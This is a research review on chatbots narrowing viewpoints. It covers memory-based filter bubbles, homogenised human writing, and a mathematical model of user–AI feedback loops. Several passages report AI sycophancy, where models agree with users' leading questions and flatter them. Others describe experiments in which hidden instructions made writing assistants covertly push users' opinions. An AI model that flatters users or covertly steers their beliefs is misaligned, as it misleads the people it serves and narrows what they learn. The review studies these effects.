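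When one of the model's own articles replaced just one of the five to ten original pages, answers to 23% of list questions collapsed, compared with 29% when such articles replaced every page. The models also cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

The simulations make collapse easier than it would be on the real web, because no person publishes anything new and each added article expands the same model's answer to the same question. A real web search about streamers also finds pages by other people and other models.

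ChatGPT already cites many pages that look model-written. Graphite's researchers ran a commercial detector on pages ChatGPT cited, and it flagged 38.9% of them in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These are a vendor's figures, without the corrections that Visokay and colleagues made, and most of the questions were about comparing products, businesses or places. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the figures were 20.6% and 27.5%. The detector also can't show whether a page began as ChatGPT's own answer to the question, as every added article in the simulations did.

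## How memory and agreement narrow what one user sees

When a model's own articles crowd search results, everyone who asks the same question gets narrower answers. A chatbot can also narrow the answers one user gets, through memory or through agreement. If it stores facts about the user, such as a complaint about supermarket profits, it can adapt later answers to them even when the questions are neutral. A sycophantic model also agrees with the opinion in a leading question, such as "Aren't supermarkets just profiteering?", even if it knows nothing else about the user. If the chatbot then stores that opinion, the two effects can reinforce each other.

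### From choosing content to writing it

The evidence for filter bubbles in recommender systems and search engines is mixed. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) cites research suggesting that people avoid opposing views less than the theory predicts, and that some seek them out. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that platforms can both widen and limit what people see, and that echo chambers mostly affect fringe groups. Simulations show narrowing more clearly, but they don't involve real users. Yang and colleagues used language models to simulate up to 20,000 shoppers over 15 rounds of recommendations, choices and retraining. In most settings, each shopper saw a narrower range of product categories over time. With the conventional recommenders, different shoppers' lists of office products also grew more alike,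 which is homogenisation rather than a filter bubble.

A recommender selects from things other people wrote, so it may hide an article about government deficits but can't rewrite it. A chatbot can leave deficits out of an explanation that looks complete, or describe their role in terms the user will find easy to dismiss. The user also can't scroll through a list of what the chatbot left out. But a chatbot can also put opposing arguments into one answer for a person who would never have clicked on an opposing article. The outcome depends on how the chatbot uses what it knows about the user.

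### Memory and repeated answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, tested whether stored preferences affect answers to questions that don't call for them. They used language models to extract one lasting preference from each of a set of real conversations, drawn from two public collections. For each preference, they then generated an open question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. In one of their examples, a user prefers Python for small programs on Amazon's cloud service. The test question would then be about which programming language to use for some other job, where Python is one of several reasonable answers.

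The researchers mixed each of these conversations with up to 50 unrelated ones to make 1,000 histories, each with its own question. Six models answered every question ten times with no history, with the full history, and with each of five memory systems. These systems store past conversations or notes on them and give the model the few items that seem most relevant. An AI judge grouped answers that would serve the user in much the same way, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups.

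| What the model received besides the question | Average change in entropy compared with no history |
|---|---|
| Full history | +2% |
| MemoryOS | −22% |
| NaiveRAG (retrieves whole past conversations) | −23% |
| MemoryBank | −40% |
| A-Mem | −40% |
| mem0 | −47% |

The average fall across the five memory systems was 34%. All ten answers were equivalent for about 6% of the questions without history, and for 34% with memory. The entropy of GPT-6 Sol's answers fell from 1.46 bits to 0.67 with mem0, which is like going from 2.8 equally common answers to 1.6.

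The full history contains the same preference, but on average it didn't narrow the answers, although it cut Claude Haiku 4.5's entropy by about a quarter. Memory systems seem to narrow answers because they pick out the preference and place it next to the question. NaiveRAG passes on the original conversations without summarising them, and it still lowered entropy, so selection alone can have this effect. The loss was also smaller when the history contained more unrelated conversations. MemoryOS reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten by 1.27 with no unrelated conversations and by 0.40 with 100.

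Tan and colleagues' 34% figure covers only questions that had produced varied answers in a trial and for which the user's preferred option was a natural reply. Many of the questions were about science, technology or the arts, where a repeated suggestion does less harm than a repeated political argument. The preferences came from real people, but the histories were fixed and nobody was using the chatbot. Each question came with only one history, so the study can't show whether different users' answers moved apart. They probably did, since the models that lost the most variety also gave the preferred answer more often, and people's preferences differ.

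### Useful options that go missing

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether personalised answers leave out options the user could have used. They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled every option the models suggested to anyone, about 20 in all, and marked which ones would be useful to each user. A model's score was the share of those useful options that its answer included. If ten options would help a user and the answer includes four of them, the score is 0.4.

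Across 13 models, the average score was 81% when the model knew nothing about the user. It fell to 55% with retrieved memories, 43% with a profile, and 40% with both. The published summary reports the full drop, from 81% to 40%, as a 41.7% degradation, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. Relative to the starting score, about half of the useful options disappeared. The effect of memory varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini barely changed with memories alone (86.5% to 85.1%) but fell to 46.9% with a profile.

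The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a separate regression on 800 records, Wang and colleagues estimate that a profile lowers the score by only 5.5 points and memory by 2.5, and they don't explain why these figures are so much smaller. An answer that discusses four options in depth also scores lower than one that lists ten. The past conversations were synthetic, and the researchers included some on subjects close to the question to make the models more likely to use them.

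### Memory and agreement

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students in the US spent two weeks asking a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context and tested the models for two kinds of sycophancy.

To test agreement, the researchers adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases where the forum had decided the poster did. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Such an answer is also narrow, because the user doesn't hear how the other person might see the quarrel. The researchers compared answers without context, answers with the student's chats, and answers with a memory profile distilled from those chats.

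| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's chats (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

As in *MemBubble*, distilled memory had a larger effect than the raw conversations for three of the five models. However, the memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the profile's content. Some of the increase in agreement was unrelated to the user. Agreement rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro even when the researchers filled the context with computer-generated chats about facts and writing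 tasks.

The other test measured whether models adopt the user's perspective. For each of ten subjects, including inflation, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained a policy that the US government could adopt, once with a student's chats as context and once without. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own political views. On average, the chats made no significant difference, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher for students whose politics the model inferred very accurately than for those whose politics it couldn't infer. The students' ordinary questions were often enough to reveal their views. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%.

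### When the user asks a leading question

Early evidence that chatbots agree too readily came from Nehring and colleagues, who rewrote 333 opinionated tweets on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism as chatbot messages and sent them to five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and the much smaller BlenderBot. On average, the models were 3.02 times as likely to agree as to disagree, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22. But agreement with a tweet that climate change is dangerous may reflect the evidence rather than the user's opinion. A better test reverses the user's opinion and keeps everything else the same. When Wang's team did this with the preferences in user profiles, 94.8% of the models' responses switched sides.

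Sharma and colleagues asked 115 Americans to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should forgive student debt, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. The researchers measured how much each person's queries favoured their existing view by taking the percentage that leaned towards it and subtracting the percentage that leaned against it.

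The share of queries that favoured the user's own view was 1.5% for web search, 15.0% for the chatbot and 16.2% for the chatbot with links. Psychologists call this preference for agreeable information selective exposure. Participants typed about three and a half queries each with the chatbot, so 15% is roughly half a query per person. The comparison also leaves out a later step in web search, choosing which results to open. People who typed neutral queries clicked on 4.5 articles that agreed with them for every 3.3 that didn't. Web users may therefore have shown in their clicks some of the bias that chatbot users showed in their questions. The participants' essays leaned towards their own views by about the same amount in all three groups.

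In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a chatbot whose answers either supported or opposed each person's opinion. They did this by changing both the chatbot's instructions and the documents it searched.

| The chatbot's slant | Lean of the user's queries towards their own view |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 42.9% |
| Neutral | 15.6% |
| Opposes the user | 12.3% |

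People who received agreement asked much more one-sided questions, which gave the chatbot further chances to agree. Users had trouble noticing the slant. They didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, although they did notice the bias when it opposed them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas, but the vast majority couldn't tell the two styles apart.

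The participants were real people, but Sharma's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and the researchers built the slant into the chatbot. An ordinary chatbot may agree less consistently, but a user may have years to get used to it.

### A paired test for filter bubbles

Jain's students gave different ratings to the explanations with and without their chats in 48% of pairs. This can't be put down to personalisation alone, because two answers without any context might also have received different ratings, and the study included no such pairs. A test for a filter bubble has to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. The following design would do that:

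1. Create matched pairs of user profiles that differ in a single belief. One user might blame supermarkets for inflation and the other the government, with the same age, job, location and taste for short answers.
2. Ask each contested question many times, in fresh conversations, with memory off, with the user's memory, and with an unrelated history of similar length. The last condition shows how much of any change comes from extra text.
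3. Ask the question in neutral words and in versions that lean each way. A neutral wording isolates the effect of memory, but real users often ask leading questions.
4. Count the viewpoints inside each answer as well as across answers.
5. Calculate diversity within each user and between users. Random splits of the answers with memory off show how different users would look by chance.
6. Build up the memory over a series of scripted sessions and repeat the test after each one. Run it on a copy of the memory, so that the test questions don't become part of the user's history.

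Suppose a model gives two users three different explanations of inflation. Without memory, both users get them in 50%, 30% and 20% of answers. With memory, one user gets them in 80%, 10% and 10% of answers, and the other in 10%, 10% and 80%. The effective number of explanations each user sees falls by a third, from 2.80 to 1.89, while diversity between users rises from 1 to 1.36. The pooled effective number falls only from 2.80 to 2.58, so it shows little of this change, as in the earlier two-user example.

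| Within each user | Between users | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Filter bubble |
| Falls | Stays level | Memory removes the same viewpoints for everyone |
| Stays level | Rises | Users get different but equally broad answers |
| Stays level | Stays level | No detectable effect |

No experiment so far has run the whole test. Tan's team measured variety for one user at a time, and Wang's team compared profiles but mainly scored missing options.

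### Tailoring or withholding

Even a clear fall in the diversity of what each user sees doesn't prove that the chatbot withheld something worth knowing. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas loses nothing when the chatbot leaves out steak recipes. For each option or viewpoint that drops out, a researcher can ask whether the stored fact about the user makes it inapplicable or only unwelcome. A user who distrusts supermarkets may dislike the explanation that deficits cause inflation, but it still applies to their question. The chatbot can include it and tailor the answer by starting with company pricing, using the user's own shopping as an example, or leaving out terms the user already knows.

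In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) use a similar distinction to label whether a stored preference should determine the answer to a question, contribute to it alongside general suggestions, or play no part. They call it a filter bubble error when the model uses only the preference but general suggestions would also be appropriate. In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

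Models often failed to recognise when a preference should not affect the answer. When shown one preference and one question, people identified such cases 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38% and GPT-5 12%, although the models were instructed to judge whether the preference applied. The test used mostly synthetic preferences about everyday requests. Whether a preference applies is harder to agree on for contested questions, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute it even for the simpler questions they used.

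Wang and colleagues calculated how often people in one group missed an option that would have been useful to them, then subtracted the rate for everyone else. They found that omissions varied with gender, age and physical health, which suggests that models were relying on stereotypes. But this measure is flawed because a group that needs an option more often also has more chances to miss it. Comparing only people for whom the option is useful would avoid the problem.

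### How long anyone has watched real users

No long field study of real users appears to have measured whether memory narrows the viewpoints they see. Yang's study used language models to simulate shoppers, and the preferences tested by Wang's and Feng's teams were largely synthetic. *MemBubble* used real conversations but no live users. Jain's study comes closest, with two weeks of real use by students, but the students did not use a chatbot with memory in that time, and the researchers generated the test answers afterwards.

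*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated sessions, comparing a chatbot with memory, one personalised through a survey, and a control. Personalisation made no difference to how appropriate or competent people found the chatbot, and people in all three groups found it more competent over time. This is mildly reassuring about how users feel, but it isn't evidence about narrowing, because users can't take a missing viewpoint into account if they don't know the chatbot left it out.

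A suitable field study would randomly switch memory on or off for consenting users over several months. Researchers would record the range of viewpoints in the answers to users' own questions, and regularly ask each user's version of the chatbot a fixed set of questions. Chatbot companies could run such a study far more easily than outsiders because they control the memory and already have the conversations.

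### Bounded personalisation and other remedies

Switching memory off would remove the first route to a filter bubble, but users would lose real benefits. In a study with 19 people, *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared assistants with and without memory over three sessions. By the third session, a typical coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without.

Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation as a compromise. A chatbot could freely adapt its tone, format and level of detail, but it would give everyone the same facts. On questions that involve values, it could adapt only with safeguards, such as telling users what it is doing and giving them control. It might remember that someone likes short answers but not which explanation of inflation they prefer. Giving everyone the same facts isn't enough to prevent narrowing, because narrow answers can be accurate. Gârbacea therefore also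 suggests that developers satisfy users' preferences only within limits that protect diversity, but doesn't test how well this would work.

A few lines of instructions can push a model toward or away from using what it remembers of a user's beliefs. *PersistBench* (2026) contains one set that forbids the model to mention beliefs or opinions from memory, and another that tells it to use the user's beliefs to frame answers in ways that "resonate with them". A developer who wants users to feel understood could easily write something like the second set without intending to narrow what they see.

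The simplest remedies have had little success in tests. Tan and colleagues found that instructing the model to give diverse responses hardly changed the results. Wording the question in ten different ways increased variety, but every memory system still did worse than no memory under the same treatment. Raising the temperature above 1 added little.

Wang and colleagues had five models consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. This largely stopped the models from bringing up irrelevant personal details. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91 out of 100. But the models still included only 36 to 53% of the useful options, compared with 71 to 87% when they knew nothing about the user. This partial fix could make a bubble harder to notice, because the answer no longer mentions the user but still leaves out much of what it left out before.

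Feng and colleagues had more success with a method that infers from the wording of a request whether the user wants a preference taken into account. They report that it resolves about 80% of the bad cases collected from a commercial assistant. In their more detailed results, the model handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, up from 48% with an ordinary prompt. Reminding the model to check whether each preference applied lowered that share to 13%. The method deals with misused preferences in general, so its effect on contested viewpoints is still unknown.

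Having the chatbot push back did little to reduce leading questions in Sharma's second experiment, where people with the opposing chatbot asked questions nearly as one-sided as people with the neutral one. Jain and colleagues suggest explaining both sides when a question has several reasonable answers, which wouldn't require the chatbot to take the opposite position. They also suggest showing users which memories shaped an answer and letting them adjust the degree of personalisation, but they didn't test any of these ideas.

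Such controls may matter more than they first appear to, since users often don't choose what a chatbot remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system had far more influence than the user over what was stored. Someone who never asked the chatbot to remember a complaint about supermarkets has little reason to look for it in the settings.

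## What happens to people's writing and opinions

Narrow chatbot answers affect public debate and sustain the feedback loop only if they influence readers. A person who reads a one-sided account of inflation may repeat it, or may argue with it and come away with the opposite view. Researchers can test for this influence by giving some participants a model and comparing them with others who have none. Most of these experiments measure what people write while they have access to the model. Few measure what people believe afterwards, and even fewer measure what they write once they no longer have access.

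### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Ninety-five worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Most people with access used it at least once. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

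Access to five of the ideas raised the ratings of individual writers' stories by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included the story's chances of becoming a published book. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

But the stories also became more alike. For each story, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser compared these increases with the range of scores among the human-only stories, which was just 8.1 points. The increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range, but the comparison is awkward because a range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. The increase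 is unlikely to be due to chance, but we can't tell from the scores whether the writers shared plots or only a tone.

Offering writers five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, perhaps because all five came from the same model. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by asking for help, but if they all ask, readers get a narrower selection of stories.

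### Where the similarity comes from

The story experiment doesn't show how much of the similarity came from borrowed material and how much from a change in the writers' own thinking. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, could separate the two because their software recorded every keystroke. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI post-trained on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press the tab key to see five suggested continuations.

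The writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text. The researchers had another model summarise each essay as key points, then measured how much wording those points shared with the points from other essays on the same topic.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
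| Share of key points that were distinct (one of four matching thresholds) | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made a statistically significant difference. Writers used the two models about equally, so the amount of help can't explain this. InstructGPT's five suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows outputs.

The text that people typed themselves hardly changed. Its mix of five-word phrases was the same with either model as without one, and people's own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The extra similarity came from the model's text that they accepted. This suggests that one short session doesn't change how people think. But the accepted text is still part of the essay that people read and that later models may train on.

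*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) analysed 1,271 ideas from 33 participants, comparing ideas from the same person and ideas from different people. Participants had eight minutes for each question, such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun or what would happen if a fog hid everything but people's feet. They used ChatGPT for half of the questions. For the rest they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

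Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards (lower between-user diversity), but each person's own ideas were just as varied (similar within-user diversity). Users would have had trouble noticing that their ideas resembled other people's, since ChatGPT also helped them produce more ideas, in more detail and across more categories. The experiment had no group that worked without a tool, so some of the difference may have arisen because the cards made people's ideas less alike.

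### An experiment in which AI ideas increased variety

A much larger experiment had the opposite result. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, and collected 3,414 ideas. Before answering, participants saw examples and ranked them by creativity. In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT and were sometimes labelled as such. Each new idea became an example for later participants, in chains of 20 responses.

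Ideas were more varied in the conditions with many AI examples. The effect size, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. Cliff's delta is 0 if two groups don't differ and 1 if every value in the first is higher than every value in the second. A delta of 0.31 means that a value from the AI condition is higher about 66% of the time. With only a few AI examples, the effect was 0.11 without labels and not significant with them. The ideas were no more creative in any condition when scored by a model trained on human ratings.

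When people saw only each other's ideas, the typical distance between ideas fell by 0.39 points with each step along the chain, on a scale where 100 means unrelated. With many AI examples, the trend was 0.53 to 0.57 points per step higher, which made it almost flat. The AI ideas seem mainly to have kept people's ideas from converging.

The results most likely conflict with those of the other experiments because the comparison groups differed. Suppose people working alone would think of ten equally common uses for a tyre. A group whose members read each other's ideas might settle on four, and people who read ChatGPT's ideas might settle on six. ChatGPT would then reduce variety compared with working alone but increase it compared with group brainstorming, even though its effect on people is the same in both cases.

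| Experiment | How people used the model | Compared with | Variety across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Asked for story ideas | Writing alone | Fell |
| Padmakumar and He | Accepted suggested text | Writing alone | Fell with InstructGPT only |
| Anderson and colleagues | Brainstormed with ChatGPT | Brainstorming with cards | Fell |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Read AI ideas, then wrote their own | Reading only other people's ideas | Rose with many AI ideas |

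How people used the model may also matter. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that working actively with a chatbot could reduce variety, while only seeing its ideas increases it. Their participants couldn't ask ChatGPT to write or refine an answer, whereas a third of the text in the co-written essays came straight from a model. The study's instructions also asked for clever and unusual uses, and many of the volunteers came from a newsletter for creative professionals, so they had more reason than most people to avoid repeating an example.

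The AI ideas also came from outside the chain, since ChatGPT had not read what the participants wrote. This steady supply of independent ideas resembles the new human texts that preserve diversity when models train on each other's output. A chatbot that retrieves or trains on people's recent writing would be less independent. Chains of 20 responses are also too short to show what happens once everyone has seen the uses for a tyre that ChatGPT suggests most often many times.

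In the wider literature, homogenisation is the more common finding, but the effect is modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They found a small, statistically significant loss of diversity between users, which publication bias did not explain. The loss was larger for brainstorming tasks that limit what counts as an answer than for more open tasks. Finding uses for a tyre looks like a fairly limited task, so task type probably doesn't explain why Ashkinaze's team found the reverse.

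If people's work becomes similar because they all draw on one source, varying the source should help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that having the model take on different personas can reduce this similarity. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the researcher Lennart Meincke recommends that teams start with their own ideas before using AI, and then try several models. Parikh's one-word census gives some reason to doubt the second suggestion, because models from rival companies often have the same most common answer.

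### Does AI make essays 70% more neutral?

The studies so far measured how similar people's texts were, not what position the writers took. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

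The paper's best-known result is that the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase. If 10% of the people without AI had written neutral essays, the figure for heavy users would have been about 17%. The introduction's phrase "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays" makes the result easy to misread. If the paper's significance test compared the two groups' shares of neutral essays, those shares must have been roughly 43% and 73%, a gap of about 30 percentage points.

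That would still be a large gap, but AI use may not have caused all of it. The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might rely more on a chatbot and would also be more likely to write a neutral essay even without one. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were as neutral as people without AI, the gap in that comparison would be only about 15 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance in a study of 100 people.

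The question of whether money brings happiness may also invite neutrality, since "it depends" is a natural answer. Kim and colleagues studied newspaper debates on questions with two clear sides, and there, essays written entirely by models were neutral only slightly more often than human ones (9.4% against 7.2%). The gap was larger for strong stances, which 76% of the human essays took, compared with 63% of the models'.

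In Abdulhai's experiment, people who used AI heavily rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them. People may therefore knowingly submit text that doesn't sound like them.

### When a model edits a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether writers can avoid these effects by asking for help only after finishing a draft. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their first drafts using an expert's comments, and the researchers had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts using the same comments.

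The students' revisions changed the embeddings of their essays only slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction. In one draft, a student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready for them. After Claude edited the grammar, the essay said that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which treats the cars as a good idea that needs more time.

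According to the abstract, models alter an essay's meaning even when asked to make only grammar edits, but the instructions used in the tests weaken this claim. In the main tests, the request to revise the grammar came with the expert's comments, which could also cover claims and evidence, so following them could mean changing the content. Without those comments, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini changed the essays only about a third as much. The prompt for "minimal" edits was an instruction to rewrite the essay at a similar length. People who ask a chatbot only to correct their grammar will probably see their meaning change less than the abstract suggests.

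### From writing to opinions

People who submit a neutral essay have not necessarily become neutral themselves. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant changes opinions by asking 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had no assistant. Whenever the others paused, GPT-3 suggested how to continue, and hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, sentence by sentence. After writing their posts, the participants answered a survey about their own views.

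Both the posts and the survey answers shifted towards the assistant's side. The survey answers are stronger evidence of an effect on belief than any measure of how similar people's essays are, because the survey asked participants directly for their views. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that biased suggestions can change attitudes.

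An ordinary assistant, without hidden instructions, may instead reinforce whatever its user already thinks, which would tend to keep people's opinions apart rather than bring them together. Jakesch's team found that when a writer argued firmly for one side, GPT-3 tended to continue in the same direction, so they inserted another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model arguing for the intended side.

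A shift in opinion can either narrow or widen the range of opinions. Suppose half the public thinks social media is good for society, and assistants persuade another 20% of the public. The split becomes 70/30, and the effective number of opinions at order 1 falls from 2.00 to 1.84. If only 30% thought so at the start, the same shift would produce an even split, and the effective number would rise from 1.84 to 2.00. Assistants that all favour one opinion narrow the range only if that opinion is already common, or if they keep persuading people until it is. Models tend to favour common answers, so the opinion they favour is more likely to be common already, but Jakesch's experiment tested only whether opinions moved.

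The experiment also used a deliberately one-sided assistant. A more balanced source may have little effect on people's positions. In the search experiment by Sharma and colleagues, for example, using a chatbot made no clear difference to the slant of people's essays.

### Borrowed words and borrowed criteria

Outside experiments, researchers look for signs of influence in the language people use. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that people are starting to adopt the language patterns of models even in speech. Speech is better evidence of this than writing, since a word that chatbots favour, such as "delve", may become more common in articles only because chatbots wrote more of them. Someone who uses the word in conversation has probably picked it up, though perhaps from other people. A prepared talk may still have started as a chatbot's draft.

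Even a real change in vocabulary doesn't show a change in belief. Two economists may both start using the word "delve" and still disagree about whether supermarket profits or government deficits cause inflation. Ideas can also converge while vocabulary hardly changes. In the co-written essays, the share of distinct single words fell only from 11.9% to 11.5% with InstructGPT, a relative drop of about 3%, while the share of distinct key points fell by about 7%.

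Style carries information of its own. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which AI polishing made it harder to predict an author's politics, personality, gender or age from a text. Readers of polished essays may therefore see the same opinions but have fewer clues about who holds them.

Peer reviews show more clearly how AI changes the content of real writing, because reviewers have to say what they think is good or bad about a paper. A commercial detector flagged 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference forbids this. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that had one human and one AI-generated review and compared the criteria the reviews used. The AI-generated reviews mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often, while the human ones were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. The AI-generated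 reviews also gave scores that were 0.3 points higher on average (4.43 against 4.13), although the study's abstract reports a "full point".

If AI-generated reviews become more common, the criteria for publishing research could change without any reviewer's opinion changing. Someone who submits a generated review may not have formed an opinion of the paper.

### After people stop using the tool

The feedback loop depends partly on how long these effects last. If they end when people stop using the chatbot, homogenisation will rise and fall with AI use, and unaided writing will stay as varied as before. Developers could still use that writing to keep later models diverse. If the effects persist, unaided writing will also become more uniform, and adding it to the training data would preserve less variety.

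There is little evidence so far on whether these effects last after people stop using AI. Jakesch's survey came after the writing task but in the same session. PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a study in which the similarity carried over into people's later activities. The researchers told PsyPost this was preliminary evidence that the effect outlasts direct use of AI.

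Chatbots might have a lasting effect because people remember their suggestions, such as an explanation of inflation, and repeat them later. People might also pick up a habit, such as settling for the first reasonable idea or always giving both sides. Remembered suggestions should affect only the topics people discussed with the chatbot, while a habit should also affect new ones.

To distinguish these, researchers could randomly assign people to write with or without a chatbot for several weeks, then take it away and give everyone the same questions, some familiar and some new. They would need to compare answers between people, because Anderson's participants grew more alike even though each person's own ideas stayed just as varied. They would also need a third group that reads suggestions written by other people. Ashkinaze's control chains converged without any AI, so some of the after-effect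 may come from seeing anyone's ideas. Repeating the unaided test a month later would show whether the effect fades.

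## When users' beliefs return to the model

If a chatbot persuades many of its users that supermarket profits cause inflation, their later messages, articles and ratings may train the next model to express the same view to more people. Unlike recursive training on model-written text, this loop can occur even if people write every word of the training data.

In each round of the loop, users and the developer treat old evidence as new. Users take the chatbot's answer as an independent opinion, although it partly reflects what users told an earlier version. The developer takes users' messages and ratings as independent evidence of what people think, although an earlier chatbot helped to shape them. Someone who hears the profits explanation from a new chatbot, an old one and a neighbour may think that three independent sources agree, when all three views trace back to the same few articles.

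### A model of double counting

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this feedback loop. It has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all estimate an unknown number, such as the share of last year's inflation that came from company pricing. At each step, every agent takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. The AI also receives everyone's current estimate, while each person receives only the AI's.

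Every agent keeps two estimates. The private estimate is the plain average of the agent's own measurements. The aggregate estimate combines the private one with other agents' reports, and it is the only one that others see. Agents combine estimates by weighting each by its precision, a measure of confidence equal to 1 divided by the variance. After *t* measurements, each with variance σ², an agent's private precision *p* is *t*/σ².

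Agents can also discount what they hear. Each person multiplies the AI's stated precision by a trust weight λ₂, and the AI multiplies each person's by λ₁. A weight of 1 accepts the stated precision in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it. The aggregate precision *q* then changes as follows:

AI: new *q* = *p* + λ₁ × (sum of the people's old *q*)

Each person: new *q* = *p* + λ₂ × (the AI's old *q*)

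The error is in the second terms, where a person adds the AI's confidence to their own as if it were new, even though some of that confidence came from the person's own earlier reports.

### The threshold

To see whether the echo grows, ignore new measurements and follow the confidence already in circulation. If the AI has confidence *a* and each person has *b*, one step turns *a* into λ₁(*N* − 1)*b* and *b* into λ₂*a*. This is the same as multiplying by a trust matrix, a table that records how much each agent trusts each other agent. An eigenvalue η of the matrix is the factor by which *a* and *b* both grow in one step when they are in the right proportion:

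λ₁(*N* − 1)*b* = η*a* and λ₂*a* = η*b*

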